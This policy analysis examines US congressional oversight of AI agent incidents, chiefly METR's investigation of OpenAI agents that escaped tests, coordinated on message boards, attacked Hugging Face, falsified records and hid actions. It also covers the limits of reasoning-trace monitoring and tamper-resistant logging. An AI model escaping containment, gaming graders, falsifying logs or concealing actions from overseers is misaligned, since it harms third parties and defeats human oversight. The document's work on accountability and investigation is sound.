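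LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that, among the witnesses, Kokotajlo wanted Congress to make developers disclose incident logs to third parties, along with the share of computing power they devote to alignment and control research. Hobbhahn argued for "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test models throughout development. He also wanted developers to preserve agents' reasoning traces. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about options for incident reporting. Much of the remaining discussion concerned who should pay for the damage agents cause, which Hawley plans to address in a bill.

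The party split was milder than usual because the chairman, unlike most of his Republican colleagues, wanted regulation. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst returned to the subject of competition with China. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough.

### What hearings add to written reports

A senator can press a witness who gives a vague answer. OpenAI could answer a letter by citing its own blog, but an executive who did that on camera would look evasive. Questions about judgement also work better in person. A form can record that on-call staff let the run of 27 June continue, but to understand why, someone has to ask them what they thought the message board was, who else they consulted, and what would have made them stop.

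Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, recently faced far more pressure than Altman had. He was scheduled for a transcribed interview with three House committees on 1 December, and a Senate Banking hearing followed two days later. The Associated Press reported that Huang acknowledged at the hearing that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Republican chairmen as well as Democrats wanted answers, and Hendrix and Jackson list members of both parties who objected when Nvidia reinstated him in November.

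The comparison also shows the main weakness of relying on hearings. Whether a chief executive appears depends on the news, the chairman and the election calendar. Hawley's hearing came ten weeks after OpenAI acknowledged the attack. The senators could not ask about Anthropic's visa applications or the false tip to the Philadelphia police because both became public after the hearing. A reporting duty would have applied to each event that met the law's definition, whether or not anyone in Congress was interested at the time.

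Members also get only minutes each to ask questions, and few have staff who can tell whether a technical answer is good or only sounds good. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and some members have looked for help elsewhere. Bernie Sanders planned a private bipartisan briefing for senators on 16 September (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The speakers included Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. An hour with someone who has read the transcripts is probably more useful to a senator than most hearings, but it leaves no sworn record.

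Hearings are also a poor way to count incidents. An executive asked how many times the company's agents had overstepped in a year would promise to answer later in writing. Routine facts belong in a standard report, and hearings are better used for disputed ones. The two work best together, because a senator who has last year's incident reports can ask why one is missing.

### The dispute over a select committee

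Several House and Senate committees claim some part of AI policy. Members who find this unworkable want a select committee, which a chamber creates for a particular subject. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders in September to create one at the start of the next Congress. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from Sen. Ruben Gallego's office, describes a panel with bipartisan leadership, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call on 29 September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). In the House, Bill Foster has joined Ted Lieu in leading the effort, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, is reportedly open to it.

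The resistance comes from colleagues whose committees already handle parts of AI policy. LaCasse reports that support may be hard to find among House Democrats on those committees. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, relays a New York Times account of committee leaders competing for credit and control, and says the House Energy and Commerce chairman announced in September that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were still debating the quickest way to put guardrails in place in late November.

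There is a reasonable case for using the established committees instead of a new panel. They already have staff and rules, and from January they will have friendly chairs, while a new panel would spend months hiring. Select committees often cannot send bills to the floor, so another committee would have to take up whatever this one recommended. Gallego's list of tasks is also long and includes national security, jobs, children, elections and energy. A panel covering all of it might spend only a week a year on agents that break out of test environments.

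A select committee would, however, have a legal advantage in investigating incidents, because the chamber would write its mandate from scratch. If the resolution named failures of control over AI agents as a subject of inquiry, a company would have little room to argue that the questions fell outside the committee's authority, as Rumely did, or that nobody had explained what the questions were about, as Watkins did. A single committee could also follow the same companies from one incident to the next, so that the Homeland Security, Commerce and Intelligence committees would not each have to learn the same facts.

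On balance, such a panel is worth pursuing if its mandate is narrow and includes subpoena power. The House could create one by majority vote, but a Senate resolution may need Republican support. Either chamber can act on the existing letters without waiting for a panel. A Democratic chair with jurisdiction could put question 13 into a subpoena in the first weeks of January.

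## The evidence needed to check a company's account

In an incident report, a company describes its own failure, and it usually holds most of the records that could contradict its account. Hugging Face could check part of OpenAI's account because the agents had left evidence on its servers. Outsiders had far less evidence about the escapes in May and June, the early alerts, and the decision to let a test continue. A reporting law must therefore specify which records a developer has to keep and who else may examine them. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best guide so far on both points, because OpenAI voluntarily gave the investigators access to many of its files and they listed what they still could not confirm.

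### What each kind of record can establish

Logs are the strongest evidence of what an agent did. They record commands, tool calls and network connections, and investigators can sometimes compare them with records that someone else kept. OpenAI reports that when it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about stolen credentials, Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service. Two companies with different interests therefore had records pointing to the same event. Logs are weaker evidence of purpose, because an entry showing that an agent downloaded a private dataset would fit theft, cheating on a test or a badly worded instruction.

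Reasoning traces help establish what an agent was trying to do. METR used them, along with the agents' messages, to correct OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' goals. But a trace can leave out what drives a model's behaviour, and training can make this worse. If the automatic graders that score a model during training can read its traces, the model may learn to write traces that score well. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders could read the traces during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and Anthropic had accidentally allowed the same thing. OpenAI has presented evidence that this did not make the traces less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

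The agents in the July attack left unusually frank reasoning traces. They went to some trouble to disguise their actions, but METR found no sign that they disguised their reasoning. Investigators may not have such clear traces next time. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, as "less monitorable". He also cites warnings from safety researchers that technical changes in the model could make this kind of investigation harder. A law that relied mainly on reasoning traces could therefore become less useful with each new model. It would be safer to make logs of actions the core requirement and treat traces as a valuable extra.

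Task prompts and scoring rules show what the company asked for, which matters because the federal definition of a control incident covers only uninstructed actions. According to METR, each agent's prompt in the ExploitGym test specified one weakness to use and included a warning that other approaches would fail. That makes it hard to argue that OpenAI ordered an attack on another company. The scoring rules explain the incentive, and anyone with the scoring code could quickly confirm that the agents were wrong about how OpenAI would check their answers.

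Alert records show when a company had a warning, so they matter most for the reporting deadline. The 27 June alert was about scanning of OpenAI's research network for openings. A record like that may not show what the on-call staff believed, and Moran's knowledge standard depends on that belief.

Staff testimony can fill such gaps. METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, and several said that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The log of any single board could not have shown that pattern. But employees forget things and depend on the company for their jobs, so their testimony is often most useful for identifying which records to request.

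Some of a company's claims cannot be checked from records alone. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. To test this, an outsider would have to run the monitor on the July transcripts, with the alert settings OpenAI uses in practice, and on a large sample of ordinary work to measure how often it raises false alarms.

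### METR's investigation of the attack

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of the investigation on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was under contract to METR. METR and Redwood published the same report on this one investigation, so it should not count as two independent confirmations, although OpenAI and members of Congress have sometimes referred to assessments by both organisations.

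The team originally planned one visit to OpenAI's offices but made three between 29 July and 16 August, spending six days there in total. OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

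The terms excluded questions about whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked. METR could therefore say a good deal about the agents but very little about the company, and a regulator would want to know about both.

METR received 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which it reconstructed into the 70,000 messages and files. It also received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were millions of words or word fragments long, too much for its three reviewers to read. The reviewers used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human, and then checked selected passages themselves. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted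 free use of the company's models worth roughly $400,000.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR identified 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined in. Agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task. The search found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

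GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because it had been one of the models in the attack. METR says it noticed no deliberate lying by its analysis agents but could not rule out that they had misled it. METR did catch ordinary errors. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive.

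There was too much material to review without relying partly on AI. Future investigators could reduce the conflict of interest by using another developer's model. OpenAI would understandably object to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could avoid this by running an openly available model on OpenAI's own machines, though it would probably be less capable.

METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and it says this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, which are critical enough to be believable. But an investigator with a legal right of access would not face this pressure, because they would not need an invitation.

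### How more data changed the findings

METR began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and received about 200 more before the first visit ended. In its first draft, METR warned that it could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August it proposed a broader set of data that would show whether it had seen all the relevant activity. OpenAI replied that assembling this would take much more time and chose to proceed with the existing data, on the understanding that METR would describe the gaps.

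During the second visit, METR measured those gaps. It took 100 random messages from the board, picked out the 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board and gave METR nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

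METR ran the same kind of test on the full collection. This time it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of six more. It concluded that the collection included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity and contained a little over 90% of the activity itself.

The additional transcripts added one of the report's main findings, that agents had successfully falsified some of their records. METR learned this only on its third visit because an earlier search for deception had missed it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding those transcripts, and METR praises its willingness to share more, but their absence would have affected an outside judgement in the same way whether or not it was deliberate. An agency that receives a selection of records should therefore run a completeness test like METR's before relying on them. The test requires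 only a second record of the same events, such as the message board or a victim's logs.

METR's account also partly answers Blumenthal's question about whether OpenAI denied the investigators information. He cites a New York Times report that OpenAI allowed access to only one week of data. METR describes nearly the same limit, though OpenAI did expand access to the data within that week.

OpenAI gave reasons for most of its limits. It chose 26 June as the start because agents first gained administrator control of the package service that day, and 13 July as the end because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates are sensible for a study of that attack, but they leave out the May escape and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems. The company said it could not reconstruct the exact time of each action with the time and computing power available. METR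 could not question the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

The usual reason for redactions was intellectual property. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim excerpts from reasoning traces, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. A statement like this is worth requiring in any reporting law, because readers cannot see the missing text, but someone outside the company has seen it and can tell them whether it matters.

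### Incomplete and unreliable records

OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But about 7% of METR's transcripts contain falsified entries, so either OpenAI's statement is wrong or its graders and monitors use different records from the ones it gave METR. If the records are different, an investigator should ask for them as well.

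Other gaps had ordinary causes. The agents' working environments sometimes reset, which erased recent activity, and some transcripts ended early. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they found the board. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents also stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs but does not know what. OpenAI's infrastructure logs would probably show whether an employee, an automatic limit or a crash stopped them. If it was an employee, OpenAI would have to explain what that person knew eight days before the company connected the attack to its own test.

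Agents could also have reached some of the evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had taken over the systems that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board in any important way, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check this against. On the same day, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Nothing published suggests that they interfered with the tool's alerts. Still, a developer should not store credentials for its monitoring tools where the agents being monitored can find them.

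The records from before July may matter most to Congress. OpenAI told METR that the 6 July rebuild erased the earlier message board, but OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it preserved the old service's storage before replacing it. METR saw one transcript from before the rebuild. If the preserved copy is intact, it is probably among the best remaining evidence about the spring escapes, and any subpoena should name it specifically.

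OpenAI says that it retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, which strengthens any claim of privilege over CrowdStrike's working papers. The logs, however, are existing business records, and a company cannot make such records privileged by giving them to its lawyers' consultants.

### The federal guidance on evidence

NIST, NSA and CISA list "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence" as the fifth of their ten practices, in the same stage as shutting down unwanted activity. The two can conflict, because wiping and rebuilding a compromised server to remove an intruder can also destroy the record of what the intruder did. In another practice, the agencies call on developers to validate and secure their monitors. They also recommend sending agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway and working with independent outside auditors.

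Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the federal agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI monitoring because of the volume of data. METR had the same problem with a single week of transcripts, so people cannot realistically read everything. They can check random samples and how often the automatic monitor misses something.

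The guidance is voluntary, so it does not stop a developer from deleting its logs after an incident. A binding rule would have to specify which records to keep, for how long, and how to protect them. It should apply from the first serious alert rather than waiting until the company confirms an incident. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to start preserving evidence on 27 June.

Tamper-resistant logging begins with storing the logs on a separate system that agents cannot reach and that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A common safeguard gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If anyone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. The codes do not detect an entry that was false when it was written. To check for false entries, investigators need a second record from a different place, and the monitored gateway would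 supply one for anything an agent sent over the network.

Reconstructing events requires accurate times. METR had to estimate when most actions took place from clues such as an agent checking the clock, and OpenAI supplied exact times for only 20 actions so that METR could test its method. The estimates were mostly good, but a law with deadlines measured in hours should not depend on them, and recording the time of every action as it happens takes a developer little effort.

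Root-cause analysis requires records from training as well as from the incident. OpenAI traced the July behaviour partly to training runs in which agents had earned rewards for cheating. In one, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a good score. OpenAI also published a chart showing that agents probed their surroundings more over "some part of training", without identifying which part. METR's terms did not allow it to examine training, so OpenAI is the only source on how training contributed to the behaviour, which is the part of the explanation that matters most for its next model.

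Congress could build a logging standard from existing guidance. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* describes an architecture that CISA published in August for federal civilian agencies. It includes a tool for checking whether a logging plan works in practice and whether the logs are usable, timely and detailed enough. CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use it too. A version for AI developers would also need to cover prompts, scoring rules and reasoning traces.

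### Casar's demand for public release

In his September letter, Casar objected that "six days of supervised access is not public release" and described the investigators as hand-picked. Both points are correct, since OpenAI chose whom to invite and no member of the public can repeat METR's analysis. Johnson reports a related criticism, that developers rely on a few little-known non-profits when they could hire established security firms. OpenAI did use CrowdStrike, but on its own side of the investigation. A large firm that a developer pays is not clearly more independent than a small one that refuses payment, and few security firms have much experience interpreting reasoning traces.

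This doesn't mean OpenAI should publish all the logs. The transcripts probably contain Hugging Face's stolen credentials and private data, along with working methods for attacking software that other companies use. The credentials are harmless once cancelled, but the private data would still be sensitive, and the attacks could still work against companies that are slow to install security updates. The raw reasoning traces also have commercial value because a competitor could use them to train its own models. Hugging Face and the other victims should have a say in the release of their data, and a demand addressed only to OpenAI leaves them out.

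Casar has a much better case for the task prompt and scoring rules, which METR and OpenAI describe but do not reproduce. Both are short and unlikely to contain personal data. OpenAI could release them with little risk, perhaps after removing a few technical details. The usual objection, that publishing a test's scoring rules helps future models cheat, is weak here because the agents had read the published ExploitGym paper and worked out how to generate the answers within hours, and OpenAI has stopped using the test internally.

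Simple counts are even easier to disclose. OpenAI could state, without releasing any transcripts, how many times its agents reached the internet without permission. Casar says this is one of the questions the company left unanswered.

### Five means of access

| Means | What outsiders can check | Trade secrets | Security | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full public release | Everything, by anyone | Lost | Spreads attack methods | Exposes users and victims |
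| Redacted release | What the company leaves in | Protected | Protected if the redaction is careful | Protected if the redaction is careful |
| Confidential inspection by an agency | Everything the agency can demand and has the skill to read | Protected by criminal law | Any copies become a target | Officials see it, the public does not |
| Yearly audits and licensed assessors | Mainly the company's controls | Protected by contract | Few people have access | Few people have access |
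| Whistleblowers | Facts that the company left out | Protected if the disclosure stays confidential | Depends on the person | Depends on the person |

Confidential inspection offers the best balance for a serious incident. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, so developers have less reason to withhold material from them than from the public. METR's visits show that inspectors can work at the company and leave the transcripts there, so there is no second copy to steal. Unlike METR, an agency with the power to demand records could set the terms of its inspection, so it could have started in April and continued to 20 July.

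The work is also affordable. METR needed three people, six days on site and a lot of computing power. The NIST centre that helped write the October guidance could supply a team of that size. The law should require the developer to provide the computing power, since the agency would otherwise have to budget for it in every large incident.

Inspection leaves the public dependent on the agency, so the agency should have to publish what it finds. Under air safety law, the National Transportation Safety Board may not release cockpit recordings, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to an accident. The same rule for AI agents would keep full reasoning traces confidential while giving the public the passages that explain what happened. The agency would choose those passages, which is the main improvement over a redacted release by the company.

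The FRONTIER Act relies more heavily on its yearly audits and licensed assessors. These suit questions a company can answer before an incident, such as whether agents can access their own logs. An auditor could pick a random day and ask the developer to reconstruct what its agents did, with exact times. OpenAI would probably have failed that exercise in June and learned from it.

Scheduled audits are poorly suited to incidents, though. An auditor who visits each March couldn't examine a July attack until the following March, when the developer may have retired the model. Very large developers would also hire their own assessors, who would have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them. Licensing helps if the Commerce Department can spot lenient assessors and is willing to discipline them. Blumenthal's own Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would also make independent auditing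 mandatory. Under either bill, the agency should keep the power to investigate incidents itself.

None of these methods is much use if nobody outside the company knows an incident took place, and an employee may be the only person able to reveal it. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI staff member who told *Time* that, inside the company, "related incidents have been happening for a while". The remark is too vague to verify, but it gives investigators a reason to ask for records of earlier tests.

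Employees who want to say more face legal risks. Federal law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. As long as no federal law requires developers to report agent incidents, an engineer who reveals an unreported escape may not be describing a violation. A reporting duty would remove much of this risk, because concealing a reportable incident would be unlawful.

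California's 2025 frontier AI law goes further by forbidding developers to punish employees whose job includes responsibility for safety risks if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is as high as the FRONTIER Act's, so the protection for reporting dangers would probably not have covered someone who reported the message board in May. Federal protection should cover reports of any reportable incident or near miss, and extend to contractors and outside evaluators, who may see the evidence first. They could send it through the FRONTIER Act's public reporting channel, and Moran's bill would need an equivalent.

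## How a report may be used against the company that files it

The details that make an incident report useful for preventing the next incident usually also help someone sue the company. A report on OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have had to explain what the responders saw and why the test continued. Officials would need those facts to judge whether the danger was over. Hugging Face's lawyers would want them as evidence that OpenAI was careless, and so might a regulator or a prosecutor. At Hawley's hearing, Paul Ohm said that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the attack, they would read like an indictment containing a confession (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

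Moran's bill deals with this conflict by barring most uses of a report against the company that filed it. The FRONTIER Act keeps reports confidential but doesn't restrict their use in court or by regulators. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make it easier to punish developers whose agents hack other people's systems.

### The protections in the AI Incident Reporting Act

Section 2(d) of the bill text from Rep. Moran's office sets out the protections. Much of their wording resembles that of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 law that requires operators of services such as power and water to report serious cyberattacks to CISA.

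Neither the Freedom of Information Act nor state and local disclosure laws would apply to the reports, so a journalist or competitor could not obtain one by requesting it from the Commerce Department. The company could still publish whatever it liked.

**Privilege.** Filing a report would not waive trade secret protection, attorney-client privilege, or the protection for lawyers' working papers. Most federal courts hold that giving a privileged document to the government waives the privilege against everyone else. Under the bill, however, OpenAI could give the department an analysis that CrowdStrike had written for OpenAI's lawyers and still withhold it from Hugging Face.

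Nobody could introduce a report as evidence, demand it in discovery (the exchange of documents before a trial) or otherwise use it in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. The same protection would cover material the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. A plaintiff could still demand logs, alert records and staff messages, which exist whether or not a company reports. An internal review that engineers also used to fix the flaw would probably be available too, because it served a second purpose.

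No federal, state or local government could use the submitted information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. These restrictions would also apply to any agency that received a report from the Commerce Department, so the FBI could use a report to pursue an outsider who had hijacked an agent, but not to build a case against the developer.

The restriction on evidence covers only cases against the developer, so it would not protect a bank that had deployed the agent or an engineer named in the report. A cautious company might therefore leave out names, and investigators would not know whom to interview. Extending the protection to employees who contribute to a report in good faith would remove this reason for omitting names.

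### Exceptions to the protections

The government could use a report to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. For example, a report of the June alert could have allowed the department to warn JFrog, the maker of the package service, more than a week before OpenAI did.

It could also use a report to enforce the reporting duty, for instance by showing that the report was late or left out something important. This exception may be too narrow to deal with lies. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but the bill keeps reports out of "any civil or criminal action" against the developer, except to enforce the reporting law. A company charged with making false statements could argue that prosecutors may not show the jury the report containing them. Prosecutors could still charge the employee who wrote it. The drafters probably did not intend this, and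 a short clause about knowingly false reports would prevent it.

Finally, the bill still lets people hold a company liable using information obtained "independently of the report". Hugging Face could sue using its own records of the attack and everything OpenAI and METR have published.

The question is harder when the report leads investigators to other evidence. Suppose a company reports that its agent broke into a university's network, an official warns the university, and the university then finds traces of the agent in its own logs. Without the report, the university might never have looked. Courts face a similar problem when a witness testifies under immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that their evidence came from a source wholly independent of the testimony. A developer would ask for the same rule here. Congress should explicitly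 reject it, because otherwise a company could weaken a victim's case by reporting the incident before the victim noticed it.

### Whether agencies and Congress could act on the information

The bar on regulatory use is the most troublesome of the protections. Suppose three developers report in one month that their agents escaped through package services like OpenAI's. The department could certainly warn other companies, but it may not be able to write a rule requiring tighter isolation. The exception for emergencies and prevention may cover such a rule, because it would help prevent a risk to public safety. But the rule would also regulate the companies whose reports prompted it, and any of them could challenge it in court on that ground.

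The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 avoids most of this uncertainty. It also restricts the regulatory use of what companies share, but it expressly lets that information inform rules aimed at preventing cyber threats. Moran's bill has no equivalent sentence and needs one. Without one, a developer might even object if the department used the developer's reports to lower the capability thresholds that decide which models the law covers.

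Other agencies would have more trouble building a case against the company. If a company told customers that its agents could not leave their test environment, and then reported 40 escapes to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission could not use that report to show that the company had deceived its customers. The commission would have to prove the escapes from other records, and without the report it might have no reason to request those records.

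The restrictions bind Congress much less. A committee hearing is not a civil or criminal action or an administrative proceeding, and it does not regulate anybody. The bill extends the restrictions to any "agency" that receives a report, but the definition it uses excludes Congress. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act are also not grounds for withholding information from Congress. A committee could therefore subpoena a report from the department, question an executive about it in public and write a law in response.

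The department might refuse a committee's request by citing the bill's requirement that it protect sensitive information. Adding a sentence to the bill confirming that committees may obtain full reports would help. Developers could reasonably ask for protections in return, such as closed sessions for technical details that would help an attacker, because the bill doesn't require the ten congressional leaders who receive notice to keep it confidential.

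### Confidentiality under the FRONTIER Act

The July text from Rep. Trahan's office keeps incident reports confidential but does not bar their use as evidence. Under the ordinary rules of evidence, a company's own statement is admissible against it, so a plaintiff who obtained a report could show it to a jury.

Incident reports might not be very difficult to obtain. The bill exempts its licensed assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, but that exemption doesn't mention incident reports. The department could still withhold confidential business information under existing law, and such information would probably make up much of a typical report. A requester could sue for the rest.

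The bill allows redactions only in documents that developers publish, such as their risk frameworks. A developer may remove trade secrets, security details and material that could endanger the public, but it must describe and justify each redaction, keep the removed text for five years and send the department a complete copy. These rules don't help a company worried about its confidential incident reports, which it must file in full.

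State attorneys general are the greater concern for developers, because those who opt in to receive reports could also sue over violations of the reporting rules. The bill preserves state laws that do not single out AI developers, so an attorney general who read about stolen user data in a report could use that information to bring a consumer protection case. State public records laws might also apply to the attorney general's copy of the report, because this bill, unlike Moran's, does not override them.

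The FRONTIER Act is therefore better for accountability, but it also gives companies more reason to write as little as possible. The bill's strongest liability protection goes to the assessors, who would be immune from suits over catastrophic harm from models they had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct.

### Powers and penalties

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
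|---|---|---|
| Commerce's access to records | Inspection and subpoena, to check compliance | Audit and assessment material |
| Who decides on a penalty | The Secretary, after notice and a chance for a hearing | A court, if the US or a participating state attorney general sues |
| Maximum for each violation | $2 million, with each day counted separately | $1 million, with each day counted separately |
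| Factors that affect the amount | Listed in the bill | None listed |
| Maximum for a report 30 days late | $60 million | $30 million |

Under Moran's bill, the Secretary could also question people under oath, investigate abroad, order a company to supply missing records and refer a case to the Attorney General. But the powers to inspect and subpoena cover only material relevant to compliance with the reporting law. The department could demand logs to check whether a report was complete. A company might resist if officials wanted the same logs to find out how its training had contributed to an incident. Since finding causes is a main purpose of reporting, the bill should also authorise inspections and subpoenas for that purpose.

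Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could order a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment after an incident. The assessment would probably produce a better technical analysis than a subpoena, but the company would pay the assessor.

If Moran's bill had been in force and the department had decided that OpenAI reasonably believed on 27 June that its agents were getting round a safeguard, the report would have been due on 4 July. If OpenAI had filed it on 3 August, 30 days late, the maximum penalty would have been $60 million, or $2 million for each day.

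The actual penalty would almost certainly be lower. The Secretary must consider the nature, circumstances, extent, gravity and duration of the violation, the company's culpability, history and good-faith efforts to comply, and anything else that justice requires. OpenAI could point out that this was its first violation, that its on-call staff had misread the alert without trying to hide it, and that it acknowledged the attack publicly on 21 July. The department could answer that a timely report would have preceded the attack on another company, and that a second alert on 5 July should have prompted a report even if the first did not. A penalty of $100,000 a day, to take an arbitrary figure, would total $3 million.

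The $60 million maximum would be less than 1.2% of three years' revenue for a very large developer, as the FRONTIER Act defines it, but it could bankrupt a start-up. The listed factors don't specifically include a company's ability to pay, though the Secretary could consider it as a matter of justice.

Daily penalties also give companies a reason to hide incidents they failed to report on time. A developer that discovered an overlooked incident six months after the deadline could owe as much as $360 million if it came forward, and nothing if nobody found out. The Secretary could treat a voluntary late report as good faith, but the company would have to trust the Secretary to do so. A low fixed cap on penalties for voluntary late reports would be safer. For comparison, the kill switch bill from Ted Lieu and Moran allows penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to *House AI kill switch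 bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, from Rep. Lieu's office.

### The argument for protecting reports

The case for use restrictions rests on three premises: that fear of liability makes companies report less or write less candidly, that legal protection removes that fear, and that the information gained is worth more than the accountability lost.

There is good evidence, particularly from cybersecurity, that companies put less in writing when they fear it will be used against them. After a hacker took data on about 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to give the plaintiffs its security consultants' report, even though the bank had arranged the work through its lawyers. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who handle such breaches and found that lawyers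 often tell consultants to leave out recommendations or to write no report at all.

A reporting duty does not solve this, because a company worried about lawsuits can file on time and say very little. Moran's bill requires a developer to describe causes only "to the extent known", so a company that avoids a written analysis has less to report. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish damaging accounts in 2026 without any legal protection, though fear of lawsuits may help explain what they left out.

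The belief that legal protection removes companies' fear of reporting is weaker. A victim could still sue and obtain the logs. Experience with the 2015 cyber law also suggests that legal protection alone does not sustain information sharing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the law lets companies share threat information without antitrust liability, and that its long-term renewal has stalled. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the law's protections were fully in force. This was mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. The 2022 law on infrastructure more closely resembles Moran's bill, but it offers little experience so far because CISA missed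 the October 2025 deadline for the rules that would put it into effect.

Aviation's experience suggests that promising immunity may not be enough if the agency collecting reports can also punish the people who file them. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after making the same mistake. They reported it within their company, but the warning did not reach TWA. The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme that promised limited immunity. Pilots did not trust it, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

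NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has collected around two million reports. By contrast, Moran's bill sends reports to the department that can fine the company for filing them late. A separate office that analyses reports and has no role in penalties would be a modest version of the NASA arrangement.

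Denmark provides the best evidence that protecting people who report incidents can work alongside a legal duty to report. In 2001 it required air traffic controllers and pilots to report incidents, made failure to report punishable and protected people from punishment for what they reported. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose much less, from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the increase came from less serious events, the near misses that companies can most easily keep to themselves. However, Denmark changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from protection.

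Pilots and controllers are also a poor comparison for AI developers. They fear losing their livelihoods over an honest mistake, and protecting them leaves the airline fully liable for a crash. Protecting a company may only save it money. A separate FAA programme spares companies a penalty if they disclose a violation, stop it at once and fix the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed under this programme that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for several more days. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. Two inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

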